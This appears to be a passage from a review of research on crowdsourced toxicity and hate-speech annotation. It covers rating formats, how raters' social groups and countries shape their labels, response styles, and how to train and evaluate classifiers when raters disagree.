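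Best-worst choices were more reliable than ratings throughout, slightly so for single words and much more so for phrases such as "not hurt" and "nothing wrong". Low reliability is partly expected for these phrases, because they are all mildly positive and differ little from one another. But annotators judged the same phrases in both formats, and only the ratings became nearly useless.

The correlations between formats allow a comparison that Kern and colleagues could not make. Across all terms, the formats correlate at 0.93. Noise alone would limit the correlation to 0.98, so only a small part of the variance comes from the format. The gap is much wider for modal and negated phrases. Workers choosing among four terms apparently place "nothing wrong" differently from workers rating it on a scale, and the higher reliability of the four-term format does not prove that its placement is right.

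Best-worst choices also save less work than the number of answers suggests. They reached a reliability of 0.95 with three answers per term, compared with ten for ratings. But each answer requires reading four terms, so workers read 12 terms for every term scored, compared with ten in the rating task. The reading is quick when the items are single words, but four long comments could take a minute or more.

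Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers rate 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. Workers changed 37% of their ratings, by an average of 1.27 points, and they changed more after longer gaps. The researchers did not run a matching test of whether workers would repeat a best-worst choice.

### Paired choices against majority votes

Most toxicity datasets use majority votes, not mean ratings. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, compared majority votes with paired choices, but only among simulated raters. They turned the choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Each item starts with the same rating, and every choice between two items is a match. The expected result for item A against item B is

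$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. After the match, A's rating changes by $k(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. If A leads by 100 points, $E_A$ is 0.64. With $k$ set at 20, A gains 7 points for winning and loses 13 for losing.

The simulation had 512 items and 100 raters. Each rater perceived an item's true value with some variation and had a personal threshold for calling it toxic. In some tasks, three raters voted on each item. In others, raters chose between two items. Choices did increasingly better than votes as the thresholds became more varied, which makes sense because choosing between two items does not use a threshold. When raters differed more in how they perceived items, or more of them answered at random, the two methods did equally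 well with the same number of answers, and choices did better only with additional answers. When raters were prejudiced against items with an irrelevant feature, both methods reproduced the prejudice, but majority voting exaggerated it.

These results depend on how Narimanzadeh and colleagues built the simulated raters. Each rater has a definite perception of every item that does not change with the question, an assumption that the experiments on real people call into doubt. The simulation also defines an item as truly toxic if its toxicity is above average, and the Elo method labels an item toxic if its rating is above average, so the cut-off is correct by design. If the same rule flagged about half of Civil Comments, where 7.6% of comments are labelled toxic, at most about 15% of the flagged comments would be ones labelled toxic. A real project would need another way to set the cut-off,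 which would probably require ratings of single comments.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues did use human raters to study how many choices the method needs. Crowd workers saw pairs drawn from 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and chose the one whose participants disagreed more. Two workers judged each of the 820 possible pairs. The number of choices needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to $N\log N$ for $N$ items, so going from 1,000 items to 2,000 would take about 2.2 times as many choices, while comparing every pair would take four times as many. They measured accuracy by how well the results matched the labels from all 1,640 answers. Nobody voted on conversations one at a time, so the method's advantage over majority voting remains untested on people.

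## Surveys of raters across social groups and countries

Different raters can produce different scores even when the question's wording, layout and answer options stay the same. Suppose one group of raters gives a comment 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and another group gives it 0. The mean is 2.0 if the pool is split equally between the groups, and 3.2 if the first group makes up 80% of it. Either score is highly repeatable as long as new raters come from the same pool.

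The mix of raters can also change which comment ranks higher. If each group's average rating for a second comment is 2.5, that comment scores above the first in the even pool and below it in the 80–20 pool. The order switches once the first group makes up more than 62.5% of the raters.

### When a question works the same way for two groups

Before comparing two groups' ratings, a researcher needs to know that the question works in the same way for both. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. They usually test it with a model of how a rater in group $g$ answers question $i$:

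$$y_i=\nu_{ig}+\lambda_{ig}\,\eta+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\eta$ is how hateful the rater finds the comment. The loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the answer rises for each unit of $\eta$, the intercept $\nu_{ig}$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is error. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, list four levels of invariance, each adding a requirement to the one before.

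| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which construct | Only the overall structure |
| Weak | The loadings as well | How the construct relates to other things |
| Strong | The intercepts as well | The groups' averages |
| Strict | The error variances as well | How much the answers scatter |

Two groups that find a comment equally hateful can still rate it a full point apart. If $\eta$ is 2 and the loading is 0.5 for both groups, but their intercepts are 1 and 2, their ratings will be 2 and 3.

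In item response models, differential item functioning means that a question works differently for two groups at the same level of the construct. For example, a question about whether comments are humiliating would function differently if women were more likely than men to answer yes, even though both groups answered nine other questions about the same comments alike. If all ten questions differed by the same amount, researchers could not detect the problem from the answers alone, because it would look like a real difference in how hateful the groups find the comments.

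One remedy is to add questions that should work the same way for everyone. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) uses four such anchor questions, on neutral subjects such as optimism or personality, in each of four American surveys to put racial groups on a common scale. The comparison depends on the anchors being neutral, so if the groups differ in optimism, the correction will introduce its own error.

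Sang and Stanton tested all four levels on hate speech. They had 170 raters answer questions about one hateful post and one neutral post, and compared raters aged 18 to 33 with older ones. Loadings and intercepts did not differ significantly between the age groups, but error variances did. Sang and Stanton conclude that older raters have different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. Unequal error variances don't support this conclusion, because they show only that one group's answers scatter more. With 27 older raters, the test could also have missed real differences in the loadings.

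Larger surveys have too many groups to test every question in every country. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) instead screens 1,299 survey questions by fitting the same model separately in five world regions and checking whether the same questions separate people sharply in each. For social liberalism, the pattern in the Middle East and North Africa had a correlation of −0.05 with the worldwide pattern, so questions that distinguish liberals from conservatives elsewhere did not reliably do so there. The screen compares only slopes, so a region could pass it and still have shifted intercepts, which would make its averages misleading.

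The same problem affects the preference labels that AI developers collect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean accurate and another may take it to mean friendly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* points out that such raters would disagree even if they wanted the same things from a chatbot. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, since each could apply their own reading consistently. A developer might personalise the chatbot if people want different things, but should rewrite the question if people read it differently.

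For toxicity labels, the most useful distinction is between a group that rates all comments more severely and a group that ranks them differently. Suppose group A rates a comment with a swearword 2 and a racist comment 4. Group B rates them 1 and 3, so adding 1 to its ratings reproduces group A's. A model with a severity term can make this correction. Group C rates them 4 and 2, and adding a constant to its ratings would still leave the swearing comment rated higher. In that case, a model needs separate labels for each group, as in NUTMEG, or a severity that varies with the type of comment.

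### American raters

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 American crowd workers to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments and deliberately included many that raters were likely to disagree on. All five raters gave the same answer on only 15% of the comments.

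Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each trait changes the odds that a rater calls a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table converts these odds ratios into probabilities for a comment that 30% of raters in the comparison group would flag.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 44% |
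| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

These figures average over all kinds of comment, so they describe general severity and would miss groups that disagree in opposite directions on different comments, as liberals and conservatives seem to. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, 641 Americans rated five posts with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearwords. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and the swearing more offensive (0.17). In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives also rated posts in African American English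 as more offensive. A single severity term for conservatives would therefore correct their ratings of one kind of post and make the others worse.

Beliefs predicted these ratings much better than race did. Raters who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, which accounts for 26% of the variance in raters' average ratings. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave them 3.59, a gap that accounts for only about 1% of the variance in a pool that was 13% Black and 85% white. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

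Sachdeva and colleagues used the Berkeley hate speech ratings to test whether a rater's severity depends on whom a comment is about. They fitted the Rasch model separately to comments about Black people and comments about white people, keeping question difficulty fixed, which gave each of 4,276 raters two severity estimates. For the median Black rater, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers were 1.42 times as high for comments about Black people as for equally hateful comments about white people. For the median white rater, the ratio was 0.97. The difference between the two ratios is more reliable than either ratio alone, because the value of each depends on how the two fits are aligned.

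Raters of the same race varied widely, and most individual raters' differences were not statistically significant, as expected with so few comments each. Krippendorff's alpha was similar among Black raters, among white raters and in the whole pool, so it did not reveal the pattern.

The pattern is less consistent in *ModelCitizens* (2025), a newer dataset. Raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than members did to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. The paper describes the higher ratings as overestimates of harm, which assumes that members of the targeted group are right. Its results do not necessarily conflict with those of Sachdeva and colleagues, who adjusted for each rater's overall severity before comparing groups. If Black raters generally rated comments as less toxic than other raters did,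 they could also give lower ratings to comments about Black people and still be more sensitive to those comments than to the rest.

Raters' labels may also depend on their opinion of the group a comment mentions. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021) asked 857 US adults how warm and how competent they considered a typical member of each of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and women. The same people then labelled 56 posts that mentioned these groups. For each extra point of competence on an eight-point scale, raters applied 3% more hate labels to posts about the group, which would amount to about 23% more across the whole scale. Their odds of disagreeing with other raters also fell by about 25% per point. Warmth made no significant difference. Experts had disagreed on these posts, so stereotypes may have less influence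 on clearer cases.

### Raters in different countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 4,554 English comments that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness from 0 to 4. The team grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. Half the comments were likely to divide raters, and another 40% mentioned a gender, religion or sexual orientation.

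*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the same ratings, found that average ratings differed between regions. The average was 1.19 in the Arab region and 1.13 in Latin America, but 0.80 in both Oceania and the Sinosphere (which includes China). The differences were significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and regional differences remained when the team controlled for age, gender or socio-economic status. Giving half the raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences but did not remove them.

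Evidence that regions rank the comments differently is weaker. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14 among raters from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 between raters from different regions. Raters in Sub-Saharan Africa agreed with one another 1.36 times as well as with raters elsewhere, while raters in the Sinosphere agreed equally well with both groups. These gaps are small compared with the gap for contentment in the three-city study of facial expressions.

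Davani and colleagues also list comments that divide the regions evenly, such as one about transgender athletes that the majority found offensive in four regions and inoffensive in the other four. These majorities can come from as few as three raters, which makes them weak evidence that the regions differ. If half of all raters everywhere found a comment offensive, each region's majority would be equally likely to go either way, and eight regions would split evenly 27% of the time.

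Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, tested whether raters from different countries disagree more than random groups of raters do. In their dataset, CREHate, five raters in each of five countries labelled 1,580 posts as hateful or not. The majority labels matched in all five countries on only 56.2% of posts. To measure how much small groups disagree by chance, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of five from the combined pool and compared them. Average agreement between countries was 78.8%, which is 2.58 standard deviations below the average for random groups. Differences between the national pools therefore add to the chance disagreement.

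In eight of the ten pairs of countries, raters in one country also applied the label significantly more often than raters in the other. A model could correct for this difference in severity. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from local knowledge. The posts mention local slang, minorities and political parties, and a rater who does not recognise a slur may miss the insult without being more tolerant of hate speech.

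Labels from Australia and Britain agreed most often (83.7%), and those from Singapore and South Africa least often (74.0%). Lee and colleagues report that agreement falls as the cultural distance between countries grows, with a correlation of −0.66. The correlation is based on ten pairs from only five countries, so the pairs are not independent. The team recruited raters through Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others, but the design cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the platform.

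### Response styles and anchoring vignettes

Differences in level may also arise because people use rating scales differently. Some people favour the ends of a scale, some stay near the middle, and some tend to agree with whatever a question states. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. If a response style is more common in one country than in another, average ratings can differ even when opinions do not.

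For example, suppose that in each of two countries a quarter of raters find a comment very offensive, half find it slightly offensive and a quarter do not mind it. In both countries, raters answer 1 if they find it slightly offensive and 0 if they do not mind it. Those who find it very offensive answer 3 in the first country and 4 in the second, because people in the second country use the ends of the scale more freely. The mean ratings are 1.25 and 1.50, a difference nearly two thirds as large as the gap between the highest and lowest regions in D3CODE.

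Some of the D3CODE results are consistent with regional differences in response style. Raters could answer that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania did so 6% of the time, compared with 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Comprehension probably doesn't explain this gap, because all the comments were in English and the regions with the most native speakers reported the most confusion. Raters elsewhere may have been more reluctant to admit confusion or to leave a question without a rating.

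Response styles could also affect Davani and colleagues' explanation for the regional differences. They asked raters how far they agreed with 36 moral statements and found that concern for care and purity partly accounted for the differences in offensiveness ratings. But someone who tends to choose high answers will score high on both the moral questions and the offensiveness scale. When the team grouped raters by their moral answers, the group that agreed most with every type of statement came mainly from the Indian, Sub-Saharan African and Arab regions. These raters may have stronger moral concerns of every kind or may just agree more readily. The team chose a questionnaire that other researchers had validated across cultures, which reduces but does not remove this worry.

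CREHate's raters chose between "hate" and "non-hate", so a preference for extreme or middle answers cannot explain its results, though a general readiness to say yes could.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes in 2004 as a way to separate response style from opinion. Each respondent rates their own situation and those of several fictional people, described in short passages that are the same for everyone. The researcher then records where respondents place themselves relative to the fictional people. In a well-known example, respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers took the vignettes into account.

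For toxicity, the vignettes would be a few fixed comments, such as a mild insult and an explicit threat. Each rater would judge them along with the other comments. The table shows invented ratings from three raters on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Rater | Mild insult | Explicit threat | New comment | Place of the new comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 4 | 3 | Between the two |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 | Between the two |
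| Third | 1 | 3 | 3 | Level with the threat |

The first two raters give the new comment 3 and 1 but rank it in the same place, so they may differ only in how they use the scale. The first and third raters both give it 3, but the third considers it as bad as a threat.

The vignette method assumes that raters use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for other comments, and that all raters find the vignettes equally toxic, so that their scores differ only because they use the scale differently. The second assumption is hard to defend here, because whether cultures find the same words equally offensive is the question under study. An explicit death threat is therefore a safer vignette than an insult about religion. All of D3CODE's raters judged five plainly inoffensive comments as an attention check, but these cannot serve as vignettes because they all sit at the bottom of the scale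 and the team removed anyone who rated them as offensive.

### How much group membership explains

Group membership can predict an individual's ratings very poorly even when the difference between groups is significant. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black raters scored anti-Black posts an average of 0.30 standard deviations higher than white raters did. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen Black rater would score these posts higher than a randomly chosen white rater about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

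A rater's country also explains little of the variation in individual ratings. Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variance in offensiveness ratings to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Salminen and colleagues had reported in 2018 that interpretations of online hate vary between countries, but more between individuals.

Orlikowski and colleagues have made the strongest case against predicting ratings from demographics. In 2023 they called it an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a group average. For *Beyond Demographics* (2025), they trained language models to predict how particular people would rate a text. Adding each rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, but training on the rater's own past ratings improved them by a fairly large margin. These four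 were the only traits that all their datasets recorded, so the result does not rule out a role for religion, politics or experience of harassment, which mattered in other surveys.

Kumar and colleagues got a similar result by adjusting the score at which a classifier labels a comment toxic. Setting this threshold separately for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and setting it for each individual improved it by 86%. A threshold adjusts only for how severely people rate, so neither figure includes any gain from letting the ranking of comments vary between people.

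Raters' attitudes to the particular comment predict their ratings best. *Who and What?* (2026) tested many traits of raters in three splits of a dataset. The only two that predicted toxicity ratings in all three were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed. Both are so close to the toxicity judgement itself that they hardly count as causes of it, so they explain little.

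In Davani and colleagues' figures, countries and regions together account for only 3.6% of the variance. This share can still matter for a classifier, because averaging reduces individual differences but not a difference that the whole pool shares. If a team averages $k$ raters from one country, individual differences contribute $39.5/k$ per cent, while the country still contributes 3.6%. With more than 11 raters, the choice of country affects the average more than the choice of individuals does. Demographics can therefore be important when a company decides where to hire a large pool, even if they are nearly useless for predicting one person's rating.

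Davani and colleagues conclude that raters' individual moral values matter more than their country's average, but their estimates don't clearly show this. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 higher, a significant effect. The estimate for the country average was larger, at 0.27, but with only 21 countries it was too imprecise to tell apart from zero.

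Some differences may look small because researchers use categories that are too broad. Sirotkina (2026) argues in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that most work on rater disagreement treats party, race, gender and age one at a time, although people judge political content from a combination of them. Suppose young women and older men rate a comment 4, while older women and young men rate it 0. If the four groups are the same size, the average rating is 2 for men, women, younger people and older people alike. Comparing the ratings only by gender or only by age would show no difference.

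Rating differences between groups can also cancel out between topics. In Sirotkina's data, 5,575 US adults rated 1,264 political images. Women gave the higher ratings to 76% of the images about guns, and men gave the higher ratings to 78% of the images about LGBTQ+ rights, so an average over all images would hide most of the gender gap.

The data also show that such gaps are hard to measure. Sirotkina randomly split the raters in each group in half and calculated each image's gap separately for each half. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.74 for political party, but only 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. Sirotkina concludes that the gender gaps are 80% noise, but that figure applies to gaps calculated from half the raters. By the Spearman–Brown formula, gender gaps calculated from all the raters would have a reliability of 0.33, so about two thirds of their variance would be noise.

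Combining categories makes this problem worse. The typical image had about 65 raters, and four traits with two values each would divide them into 16 groups of about four people. Multilevel models help by pulling the estimate for a small group towards those for similar groups. In 2023, Homan and colleagues applied such models to DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues built to study how a diverse pool of raters judges the safety of chatbot conversations. However, when a group has very few raters, its estimate depends mostly on the assumption that it resembles the others.

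### What crowd workers can show about a country

None of the large surveys of toxicity and offensiveness drew a random sample of a country's people. D3CODE's raters came from an online survey panel, said they read and wrote English very well, and lived in countries the panel could reach. Its average rating for Egypt therefore comes from people who probably have more education and spend more time online than most Egyptians.

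Researchers can correct for some imbalances in their samples. In D3CODE, 60% of the raters from Sub-Saharan Africa were 30 or younger, compared with 31% in Oceania, and the team checked that the regional differences remained after controlling for age. Kumar and colleagues argue that their estimates should hold even though their sample does not match the US census, because their model controls for each demographic group. Both corrections assume that crowd workers resemble people of the same age or background who never do crowd work, and researchers cannot test this assumption with data from the platform alone.

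One country's unusual pool of raters can also change a conclusion about many countries. Raters in China gave the lowest ratings in D3CODE, below 0.6 on average. More than two thirds of them were between 30 and 50 years old, compared with less than half of the raters in every other country. Davani and colleagues warn that the low ratings may be an artefact of that pool. They found no significant relationship between a country's cultural similarity to the United States and its ratings when they included China (p = 0.18), but when they excluded it, the more similar countries gave significantly lower ratings (p = 0.005).

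Convenience samples are better suited to showing that labels depend on where a team recruits. If two pools rate the same comments on the same form and their averages differ by more than chance would explain, the labels depend on the pool, even if neither pool represents its country. Developers often need to know this, since they will probably hire from the same platforms.

Using raters with similar backgrounds can hide how much ratings depend on the raters' social group or country. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) had four raters grade answers to questions about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru. Differences between the raters accounted for only 1.1% of the variance in the grades, compared with 33.7% for differences between the questions. All four raters were undergraduates at Arizona State University who had trained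 on the same scoring rules, so the 1.1% does not measure how much the grades would have changed with raters from Ecuador or Peru.

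## Tests of classifiers trained on disagreeing raters

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are labelled comments not used in training, and report how often its answers match the labels. Raters from the same pool labelled both the training and held-out comments under the same instructions. If the classifier has learned mistakes that the raters share, the test therefore counts those mistakes as correct answers.

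### Mistakes that training and test labels share

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic by the written definition. The raters label all 100 correctly, but they also label 50 friendly comments toxic because they misread expressions from a dialect they don't speak. One classifier has learned to copy the raters exactly, and another follows the definition.

| Classifier | Comments flagged | Match with test labels | Correct by the definition |
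|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters | 150 | 100% | 95% |
| Follows the definition | 100 | 95% | 100% |

The worse classifier gets the higher test score, even though a third of the comments it flags are harmless, all of them in one dialect. Adding test comments or hiring more raters from the same pool would not change the result. If the 50 wrong labels had instead been spread randomly across the comments, no classifier could have learned to predict them. They would only have lowered the highest score any classifier could reach, as in the attenuation formula.

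When some test labels are wrong, two classifiers can get the same accuracy score even though one is right more often. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which 10 of every 100 labels are wrong. A perfect classifier scores 90% on it. A classifier that repeats all 10 wrong labels and makes 10 other mistakes also scores 90%, though only 80% of its answers are right. Researchers can correct the score if they assume that the classifier's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, but Resnick and colleagues consider this assumption unsafe.

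*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that tweets with features of African American English were more likely to be labelled toxic in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive as they were tweets by other people. In an experiment, raters who were told each tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race were less likely to call the tweets offensive than raters who saw only the text.

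In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) cite this experiment as evidence that labels depend on context that raters seldom get. The experiment does not prove that the lower ratings are correct, because raters who learn an author's race may become reluctant to criticise anything the author wrote. But a held-out test could not have detected the difference, because its raters, like those who labelled the training data, would not have had that context.

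Testing a classifier with different raters is more informative than testing it with the same ones. Resnick and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Sen and colleagues, in which algorithms that did well against labels from Mechanical Turk workers could do worse against labels from other groups of raters.

### Judging a classifier against individuals

A majority label hides disagreement among raters, even when nobody has misread anything. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring how many people would agree with a classifier's decision instead of how many majority labels it matches. To avoid penalising the classifier for raters' slips, they tried to estimate each rater's stable opinion, meaning the answer that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers.

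Their method uses raters who labelled the same comment twice. If a rater departs from their stable opinion with probability $p$, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip. The rate of self-contradiction, $r$, then gives the slip rate:

$$r=2p(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

Civil Comments contains 100,696 repeated ratings. Gordon and colleagues grouped the comments by how their raters split, because people probably slip more often on contested comments. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters labelled "toxic", individual raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a slip rate of 17.6%.

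The next step removes the slips from each comment's ratings. If a share $s$ of raters called the comment toxic, the estimated share who hold that stable opinion is

$$s^*=\frac{s-p}{1-2p}$$

For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, the adjusted toxic share is $(0.60-0.176)/(1-0.352)$, or 0.65. Gordon and colleagues report 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and 18% slips to discard, which gives nearly the same share once the slips are removed. Random slips pull every comment towards an even split, so correcting for them moves the share away from one half. Finally, Gordon and colleagues draw ten labels per comment from the adjusted shares and score the classifier against all ten.

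The table gives results for a classifier with a popular design from a public competition on these data, and for a hypothetical one that always gives the majority's answer. ROC AUC is the probability that a random toxic item gets a higher score than a random non-toxic one, so 0.5 is chance. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of toxic labels that the classifier catches.

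| Classifier | Measure | Against majority labels | Against stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | ROC AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Trained | Precision | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Trained | Recall | 0.827 | 0.499 |
| Knows the majority | ROC AUC | 1.000 | 0.734 |
| Knows the majority | Precision | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| Knows the majority | Recall | 1.000 | 0.494 |

The trained classifier's ROC AUC fell by a quarter, mostly because a classifier that gives one answer per comment cannot match both sides when raters disagree. About half of the stable "toxic" opinions concerned comments that most raters had judged non-toxic. The correction mattered less on tasks with clearer answers. Always giving the majority's answer was still 99.7% accurate for the meaning of an ambiguous word and 91.1% for the object in a photograph.

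Gordon and colleagues describe the imaginary classifier's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. That is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which rewards finer distinctions than yes or no. Suppose a third of comments offend nobody, a third offend 40% of people and a third offend 90%. A classifier that predicts the majority's answer gives the first two groups the same label, and its ROC AUC against individuals' answers is 0.82. A classifier that predicts the share of people offended reaches 0.91.

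The size of the correction is also uncertain. Gordon and colleagues estimated slips a second way, from patterns of agreement among raters, which gives the imaginary classifier a ROC AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.697 without correction. When they checked the method on 577 comments that some people had labelled at least three times, it closed only about a third of the gap between uncorrected scores and scores against each person's most frequent answer.

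Later researchers have treated such corrections more cautiously. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also assumes that some ratings are noise, and estimates a ceiling on how well any classifier could predict emotion labels without that noise. It claims that a classifier has reached a given share of this ceiling only if the claim holds under the least favourable assumptions, and otherwise gives a range.

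Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the scores, because scoring against a majority vote can rank the worse of two classifiers higher. Suppose 60% of comments each offend 40% of people, and the other 40% each offend 90%. A classifier that flags everything agrees with a random person 60% of the time, and one that flags nothing agrees 40% of the time. Against the majority vote of a very large panel, the first classifier scores 40% and the second 60%. Resnick and colleagues don't correct for raters' slips.

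This advice suits questions of opinion. If a written policy gives every comment a right answer, and a mistake on a borderline comment does as much harm as a mistake on an obvious one, Resnick and colleagues advise getting the right answers for at least a sample of comments. They prove that without these answers, no panel size is guaranteed to give the correct score.

They also express a classifier's performance as a number of raters, which is the size of the smallest panel whose combined answers predict another rater's answer as well as the classifier does. Wulczyn and colleagues' classifier of personal attacks is equivalent to 4.2 raters, or 7.6 after an adjustment to its scores, though the margin of error is wide. A classifier of news credibility was equivalent to only 0.48 raters, so asking one person about each story would have been more informative. A classifier can be equivalent to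 several raters even if many individuals reject its answers, because a panel's answers would not satisfy everyone either.

### What a classifier can learn from a split vote

Developers can also change what they train the classifier to predict. Suppose four raters split two to two on whether the mayor comment is toxic.

Developers usually train a classifier to predict the majority label, which here is "toxic" if at least half of the raters called the comment toxic, and score it by accuracy or ROC AUC. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* that classifiers trained this way have low confidence on comments that divide raters. Training on the raters' separate answers raised the classifiers' confidence, which the researchers count as an improvement. Higher confidence is not always better, though, because a classifier should predict a probability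 of 0.5 for a comment that half of people find toxic.

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, as in the labels Wulczyn and colleagues tried, so the target for the mayor comment is 0.5 for each answer. Developers score the classifier by the distance between the predicted and observed shares. Researchers compare methods for predicting these shares in the Learning With Disagreements competitions. The first, in 2021, had only one subjective task, on humour. The organisers limited the second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), to subjective tasks because they considered majority labels obviously inappropriate for them.

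*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) explains the new scoring rules for the third competition, held in 2025. Earlier competitions had used cross-entropy, which later research found to behave oddly as a score. For unordered answers, the organisers replaced it with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares of raters giving each answer. If a classifier predicts that 70% of raters will call the mayor comment toxic and 50% do, the distance is 0.2 for "toxic" plus 0.2 for "not toxic", or 0.4.

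For ordered answers they used the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps each share has to move. In one example, four people rated a reply's sarcasm on a scale from 1 to 6 and answered 1, 1, 2 and 3. Predicting that everyone answers 2 gives a distance of 0.75, and predicting that everyone answers 6 gives 4.25. The Manhattan distances would be 1.5 and 2.0, although the second prediction is far worse. Counting steps assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced.

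Even a perfect prediction scores poorly when few people rated each item. The competition's irony dataset has about five raters per item. If half of all people would call an item ironic, five raters can't split evenly, and the correct prediction of 50% has an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from their ratings. Differences between good entries can therefore be small compared with the distance that chance produces.

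Soft labels do not record who gave which answer. To keep this information, developers can give each rater a separate output. A shared network turns the comment into a list of numbers, and a small final layer for each rater turns these into that person's probable answer. Training reduces

$$-\sum_i\sum_{j\in A_i}\log p_j(y_{ij}\mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the comment, $A_i$ is the set of raters who judged it, and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to rater $j$'s actual answer, $y_{ij}$. Raters who did not see the comment have no effect on the sum. According to Resnick and colleagues, a 2022 study by Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran found that this method predicted majority labels at least as well as training on majority labels did. The model's uncertainty also tracked the raters' disagreement. But a new rater has no output, and a pool of thousands needs thousands of final layers.

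Rater embeddings suit larger pools of raters. The model learns a short list of numbers for each rater, and one output shared by all raters combines that list with the numbers for the comment. Raters who answer alike tend to get similar lists, so the model can use one person's ratings to predict another's. The 2025 competition scored predictions for individuals by the share of wrong answers or, on ordered scales, by the size of the error relative to the scale's range. On the six-point sarcasm scale, which has a range of 5, predicting 2 for a rater who answered 4 is an error of 40%.

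*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses such predictions to make the choice of raters explicit. The developer decides who should sit on a jury, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with raters from the dataset who have those traits, predicts each one's answer and averages the answers. It repeats this with other raters who fit the description and takes the median of the averages as the final score. As with a pool of raters, the mix of groups on the jury can change the score. Researchers can check the predicted answers against those of real raters, but they can't use data to establish which jury is the right one.

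*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 110 papers on learning from disagreement and finds that models have gradually moved from predicting one label to predicting the labels of individuals and groups, and whole label distributions. The most successful models treat raters as different but related, so the estimate for a rater with few ratings stays close to the estimates for other raters. Few models include question wording or screen layout, although both change the labels. A model trained on answers to one form of a question may therefore attribute the effects of that form to the raters.

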